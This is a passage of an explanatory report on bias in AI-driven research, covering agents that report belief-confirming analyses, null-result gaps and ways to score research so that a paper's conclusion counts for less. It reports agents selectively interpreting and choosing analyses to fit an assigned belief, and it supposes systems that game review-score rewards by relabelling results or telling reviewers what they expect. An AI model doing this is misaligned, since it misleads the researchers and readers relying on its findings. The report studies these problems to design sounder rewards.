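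Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that telling agents what to believe can change the results they report. Agents were given a belief about a question, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare, and asked to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs reported different effects, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposite views on immigration. The human gap is disputed, but the agents' gap is easier to interpret because the stated belief was the only planned difference between the agents.

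The two sides started with nearly identical results, which diverged as the agents chose what to try next. Two agents got small, mostly negative estimates from much the same simple model. The one told to oppose immigration interpreted them as evidence that immigration weakens support for welfare, while the one told to favour it treated them as possibly distorted by differences between countries and adjusted for those differences. Either response could be reasonable, but each agent was stricter with results that contradicted the position it was assigned. The gap widened further when the agents chose which analysis to report.

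A model reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reported analyses, and passed the two sides at similar rates. Human experts also checked 40 of the analyses, and 78% of those passed with a majority of reviewers. The reviewers judged a summary of the variables, sample and statistical model, so the similar pass rates don't show that they would have treated the conclusions equally. Still, the results show that an agent can reach the conclusion it was told to believe with an analysis that most reviewers would accept. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so producing many to choose from would be cheap.

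### The null result gap

Research systems also learn from a literature that reports mostly successes. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) measures this distortion with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. In the paper's psychology example, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 0.36 was measured in the project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The 0.92 is an assumption in Chauhan's example, though it is close to the 91.5% that Fanelli counted in psychology and psychiatry. The 0.56 is a rough estimate because the two numbers describe different sets of papers and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original hypothesis was false.

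The gap depends heavily on which hypotheses researchers test and how well they test them, so despite its name, it doesn't measure how many null results are missing. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, half of them true, with 80% power, and publish only the significant results. About 94% of the published findings will be true, so the gap will be only 0.06, even though more than half the studies are missing. If only a tenth of the hypotheses were true and power were 25%, the same filter would produce a gap of 0.64.

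Chauhan then argues that automated research systems will make the distortion worse. Chauhan multiplies three factors to get 2.18: 1.4 for finding mostly positive papers, 1.3 for summarising them too favourably, and 1.2 for automated reviewers that reward fluent, positive and novel claims. Chauhan acknowledges that none of these factors was measured in a working research system. The third factor matters most for review scores. It is based on evidence that models favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, which is a reason to distrust model reviewers but doesn't show that they prefer positive results, let alone by 20%.

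### Whether review scores have changed any system's conclusions

No known study has isolated a drift towards positive or expected conclusions in a system rewarded with review scores. The agents that reported effects in data that contained none were responding to their instructions. The judges in AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory chose between finished experiments and did not train a system to produce different ones.

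An experimenter could test for such a drift by training two copies of the same system on simulated data in which the true effects are known. Reviewers would see the results in one copy's papers but not in the other's, and the experimenter would count how often each copy claimed an effect that wasn't there. If both copies made more false claims after training, something other than the reviewers' reaction to results would have to be causing it, such as a change in writing style. To test for a drift towards expected conclusions, the experimenter would also have to vary what the reviewers believed.

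Any drift would also depend on whose scores the system received. Luo and colleagues mention that a paper by AI Scientist-v2 passed peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, though one acceptance is little evidence of which results the referees preferred. If a workshop asks for negative results, its referees have reason to give high scores to a clear account of a failure. A system trained on those scores might learn to report failures, or even to exaggerate them. CycleReviewer was trained on reviews of submissions to ICLR itself, so a system trained on its scores would be rewarded for what those referees liked.

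## Scoring research so that its conclusion counts for less

Developers who reward a research system with review scores could make a paper's conclusion matter less in four ways. They could hide the results from the reviewer, set the reward before any results exist, measure and correct for reviewers' preference for certain results, or wait to see whether the findings hold up.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
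|---|---|---|
| Hide the results of a finished study | The reviewer's reaction to the result | The authors' choice of which analyses and studies to submit |
| Fix the reward before results exist | That reaction, and the gain from searching for a pleasing result | Preferences about questions |
| Measure the preference and subtract it | The average advantage of a pleasing result | Differences between papers, and errors in the measurement |
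| Reward later outcomes, such as replication | Most of the dependence on reviewers' opinions | Long delays, and many papers that nobody checks |

### Refereeing without the results

*Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* for which referees and editors judged every paper without its results. Authors could submit a finished study with the results taken out, or a plan for a study they hadn't carried out. The journal received 19 submissions, nine of them plans. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight papers without consulting referees, and referees read the other ten, of which the journal accepted three.

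Only 37% of invited referees declined to review, compared with the journal's usual 47%. The editors thought the reviews were better than average and paid more attention to the theory and to whether the design could test it. Referees also objected when authors listed so many hypotheses that one was bound to succeed. But the same papers never went through ordinary review, so nobody can tell whether hiding the results changed which papers the journal accepted.

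Referees found it hard to decide whether a study would be worth publishing if it found nothing. For many of the rejected papers, and even one of the accepted ones, they concluded that a null result wouldn't advance the debate. Some thought the theory was so implausible that nobody would learn anything from seeing it fail. Others thought the experiment was so far removed from the theory that a null result would only show that the test was poor. Mahoney's referees had also complained when he showed them no results. Some of this difficulty may be useful, since the quality of a test doesn't depend on what it finds, and referees who see a significant result may forget to check whether the test was any good.

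Matthew Winters, who refereed one of the papers, told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that the experience made him wonder how much persuasive writing influenced by results could sway him. Removing the results from a paper doesn't necessarily remove that influence, because researchers who know their study worked may well write a more confident introduction.

Referees may also guess the result from the authors' decision to hide it. Suppose half of all studies have null results, and 30% of authors with null results choose results-blind review, compared with 10% of those with positive results. Three quarters of the blind submissions will then have null results, and a referee who suspects this can score all of them lower. Findley and colleagues raise this possibility for human authors. Developers could avoid the problem by hiding the results of every paper their system writes.

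The pilot provides little evidence about authors who already know their results, because none of the three accepted papers came from such authors. Two teams collected their data after the journal had accepted their plans, and the third had data but hadn't analysed them. The journal's regular editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, told The Monkey Cage that the benefits vanish if authors rewrite a design to suit their findings and then hide the findings. The editors didn't expect to repeat the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016), Findley confirmed that the journal wouldn't offer results-free review as a regular option, although the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* planned to.

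A randomised trial could show whether hiding results from referees changes what a journal publishes. *BMC Psychology* planned to run one after a short pilot, according to Times Higher Education's *Journal tries ‘results-free’ peer review*. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, reports that 14 of the first 50 papers entered the pilot. The journal ran the pilot from 2016 to 2020 and then closed it, apparently without running the trial.

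*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), by computer scientists who study search engines and recommender systems, recommends a pilot in which authors submit a full paper and a version without results at the same time. The same referees read the version without results first, and see the results only if they have accepted the paper in principle. Submitting both versions at once prevents authors from changing their results after acceptance without leaving a trace.

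### Setting the reward before the results exist

A research system could instead submit a question, a design and an analysis plan, and receive its score before running the study. That score would be its whole reward, as long as it followed the plan and reported whatever it found. The system would then gain nothing by running 20 tests of false hypotheses and reporting the best result, a strategy that worked in the example based on Emerson's referees.

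This works only if the program hasn't seen the results. Ansell and Samuels point out that authors could register several designs and submit only the one that worked. A program that can analyse a dataset in seconds could do the same before it writes its proposal. Developers can prevent this by withholding the data until the reviewer has scored the plan, which is easier to enforce with a program than with a team of scientists. Withholding the data won't help with a famous dataset if the model's training data included discussion of its results.

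Journals use the same approach for registered reports. Foster, Karlan and colleagues, in *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*, describe the first year or so of a scheme that the journal began in 2018 and later made permanent. The journal received 46 proposals and accepted 5 of the 30 it had decided on, or about 17%, compared with 6–8% of its ordinary submissions. The higher rate may only mean that researchers who write detailed plans are more careful than most. Referees and editors often found the proposals hard to judge, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they had been relying almost too heavily on a full set of results tables.

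Even when reviewers can't favour a result, they can still favour some research questions over others. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that review before the results exist discourages risky research, while review of finished work encourages it.

In the songbird example, referees who are 90% sure of the sun theory would change their belief by 0.23 after a contrary study and by 0.08 after an agreeing one. They expect the contrary result only a quarter of the time, so they expect the study to change their belief by about 0.11 on average. A researcher might have private reasons to be 90% sure that the bird doesn't use the sun. She would expect the contrary result three times in four, and so an average change of about 0.19 in the referees' belief. This gives her a good reason to run the study if the referees will judge her finished paper,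 but if they judge her proposal, they will use their own lower estimate to decide whether she can run it.

Grant panels have long judged proposals that have no results yet, and they seem to be cautious. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research, mainly at the stage when panels saw only a short description and a CV. *Choose Your Moments* notes that funding agencies typically average their reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings or to be funded. A reward for a research system could at least leave out the applicant's history.

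The evidence from journals is less clear. Findley and colleagues expected authors to choose smaller questions, such as a test between two established theories, because even a null result would be interesting. They disagreed about whether this would be a loss. Foster and colleagues hoped that guaranteed publication would encourage riskier projects, but the proposals they received seemed about as risky as ordinary submissions.

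Politics can also affect a reviewer's opinion of a question, as may have happened when ethics boards rejected proposals to study hiring discrimination. Developers could ask the reviewer to rate a proposal's importance twice, once assuming a positive result and once assuming a null one. The two ratings will differ if the question scores well only when the answer is welcome.

### Swapping the result and measuring the gap

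If developers want reviewers to see the results, they can measure how much a result changes the score. The procedure is a matched-manuscript experiment on the reviewer they plan to use:

1. Collect papers like those the reviewer will score.
2. Write two versions of each, one with a significant result and one with a null result, keeping the sample size and standard error the same.
3. Change everything that depends on the result, including the abstract, p-values, confidence intervals, figures and discussion.
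4. Have the reviewer score the two versions separately, so that it can't compare them.
5. Subtract the null version's score from the positive version's, and average the differences.

The number of pairs depends on how much these differences vary and how small a gap the developers want to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the formula is:

pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

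If the standard deviation is 1.0, detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes (2.8 × 1.0 / 0.2)², or about 196 pairs. A gap of 0.1 would take about 784. Averaging several scores for each version reduces the number of pairs needed, but only to the extent that the variation comes from inconsistent scoring and not from real differences in how the reviewer treats each paper.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, used a similar design to test another part of a paper, the statement ICLR now requires on how authors used AI. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only this statement, creating up to nine versions of each paper. Some statements said that the authors had used no AI, some that AI had helped with the writing or code, and some that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Six AI reviewers scored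 each version twice. The study is preliminary and used only one wording for each kind of help.

No reviewer's scores changed significantly when the statement reported help with writing, code or research. Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower scores when it reported using an agent. Leysen and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if it remained so after correcting for the number of comparisons. An audit of several reviewers would need the same correction.

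Leysen and colleagues also checked whether the lower scores would change decisions. They simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, using one set of reviews of the original versions, which report no AI. They then judged each accepted paper again, once by a review of its agent version and once by a second review of its original version. Because a reviewer may accept a paper once and reject it the next time even if nothing in it has changed, they subtracted the rejections of original versions from the rejections of agent versions.

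| Reviewer | Average drop in score (out of 10) | Extra accepted papers rejected, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, score only | 0.19 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, after writing a review | 0.13 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, score only | 0.48 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, after writing a review | 0.32 | 8 |
| Jev, most likely score | 0.11 | 13 |
| Jev, expected score | 0.44 | 77 |

(The figure of 10 for Sonnet did not pass the correction.)

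Jev gives a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. Its most likely score can take only six values, so a small change in the probabilities often leaves it unchanged. Its expected score, the average weighted by those probabilities, falls with even a small shift towards lower scores, and many papers lie just above the cut-off. Argon's score fell by about as much as Jev's expected score, but far fewer papers lost their place. If developers use a finely graded score as a reward, even a small preference for positive results could therefore often determine which of two similar drafts gets the higher reward.

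Another useful feature is the version that says AI did all the work. Every reviewer scored it lower, so they had all noticed the statement. A result-swap audit needs a similar check, such as a version whose abstract reports an impossible result, because Alharbi's models often overlooked reversed results. If a reviewer doesn't react to the impossible result, its equal scores for the other two versions are very weak evidence that it is impartial.

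Two reviews of each version in 196 pairs would cost about $45 at the average price Leysen and colleagues paid, about 5.8 cents per review. Writing convincing pairs would be harder. They had to replace only one short section, and in a few papers the reviewers still noticed that it clashed with the rest. Changing a result affects far more of a paper, often including the choice of follow-up experiments, so the edited version may no longer make sense.

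If the null version is always the edited one, the reviewer may mark it down for bad editing. An experimenter can reduce this problem by starting with equal numbers of positive and null papers. Suppose the reviewer adds 0.2 points for a positive result and takes off 0.3 for signs of editing. Originally positive papers will show a gap of 0.5 in favour of the positive version, and originally null papers will show a gap of 0.1 in favour of the null version. The average is 0.2 in favour of the positive version, which matches the reviewer's bias as long as editing does equal damage in both directions. The experimenter can also start from registered reports, whose authors wrote their introductions and methods before they knew the results, and add two different results sections to each.

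### Subtracting the gap

Suppose an audit finds that positive papers score 0.2 points higher, and the developers subtract 0.2 from the reward for every positive paper. With 196 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. The correction could therefore remove less than two thirds of the preference, or subtract more than three times as much as it should.

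An average correction can also be wrong for most individual papers. When the statement reported an agent, Argon lowered its score for 44 papers, raised it for 8 and left the other 95 unchanged. Adding the average drop of 0.48 to every score would overcorrect most of them, because most papers had lost no points. An average correction would suit Jev's expected score better, because that score fell for 144 of the 150 papers.

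Once the correction is in place, a system that loses points for positive results may learn to describe a significant result as "mixed" to avoid the deduction. Training may also produce drafts unlike those in the audit, as happened with CycleResearcher, whose selected papers got much higher scores from its reviewer model than from people. Developers would need to repeat the audit on new drafts.

They could avoid some of these problems by writing a second version of every draft, with the result switched between positive and null, and rewarding the average of the two scores. A positive draft and an otherwise identical null draft would then get the same reward, even if the reviewer's preference varied from paper to paper. But this doubles the number of reviews and requires a program that can reliably change a draft's result without spoiling the rest of it.

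Leysen and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for AI-use statements, which is to hide them from the reviewer. A reviewer has little use for these statements, but hiding the results would make reviewing a good deal harder.

### Waiting to see whether findings hold up

A reward could depend on whether another team gets the same result. This would make flattering the reviewer pointless, though the system might still choose safe questions whose results are sure to replicate.

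Some journals already do a simple kind of replication, which is to rerun a paper's analysis. Findley and colleagues mention that the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* has a staff member reproduce all the reported findings before publication. This can expose coding errors, like the spreadsheet mistake in a well-known 2010 paper on government debt. It usually can't show how many other analyses the researchers tried, because most researchers share only the data behind their final results, so testing for that takes new data.

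New data can take years to collect. When Foster and colleagues wrote about their scheme, it had been running for more than a year and they were still waiting for the first completed paper. Replicating that study might take as long and cost as much as the original. A training run can use thousands of scores, but the large replication project in psychology covered only 100 studies.

Developers could replicate a random 5% of papers and multiply the reward for each success by 20. The average reward would be the same as if they had replicated every paper, but it would be much noisier. If 60% of findings replicate, developers would need nearly 50 times as many papers to estimate the average reward equally well. They must also choose the papers at random, because if people mostly replicate surprising or famous findings, a system can protect its reward by producing dull findings that are less likely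 to be checked.

Replication can favour null results from weak studies. If the reading programme really adds 3 points and the trial with 200 pupils misses the effect, a second trial of the same size will also miss it 71% of the time, and the system will be rewarded for a wrong conclusion. The second study has to be large enough to detect an effect that the first one missed.

In machine learning, where repeating an experiment may take only hours of computing, replication could become a regular part of the reward. In slower fields, a few replications would be more useful for checking whether high review scores go to findings that hold up.

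### Checking the study after the results are in

Hiding results also hides evidence that something went wrong. Findley and colleagues discuss a paper by LaCour and Green (2014) that reported large, lasting changes in people's support for gay marriage after canvassers visited them. The journal retracted it over alleged fraud, which other researchers had uncovered while working on a replication. Findley and colleagues think that reviewing the paper without its results might have brought more scrutiny of how the data were collected. But a referee who saw only the design could not have noticed that the reported effects were much stronger than those in nearly all earlier studies of persuasion.

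Ansell and Samuels make the same point about any misconduct that happens after the design is complete. Honest mistakes are hidden too. A surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study's soundness, as in the songbird example, but a reward fixed in advance does not reflect that doubt. Subtracting the gap has a milder version of this problem, since it removes reasonable suspicion along with unreasonable preference.

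Someone therefore has to check the study after the results are in. In the *BMC Psychology* pilot, the same referees then read the full paper, and the journal could reverse its decision only if the results and discussion departed from the aims and methods without justification. This rule protects null results, but invented data can also fit the plan. For a research system, the check should also cover whether the experiments took place, using the kind of logs and code that helped the model in Luo and colleagues' study detect selective reporting.

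Checking research for faults can bring back the preference for belief-confirming results if reviewers look harder at results they doubt. If an AI system loses its reward whenever reviewers find a fault, it will earn more by reporting what they expect. Developers could prevent this by basing the reward on the same checks for every study. They could still investigate surprising results further before anyone relies on them.
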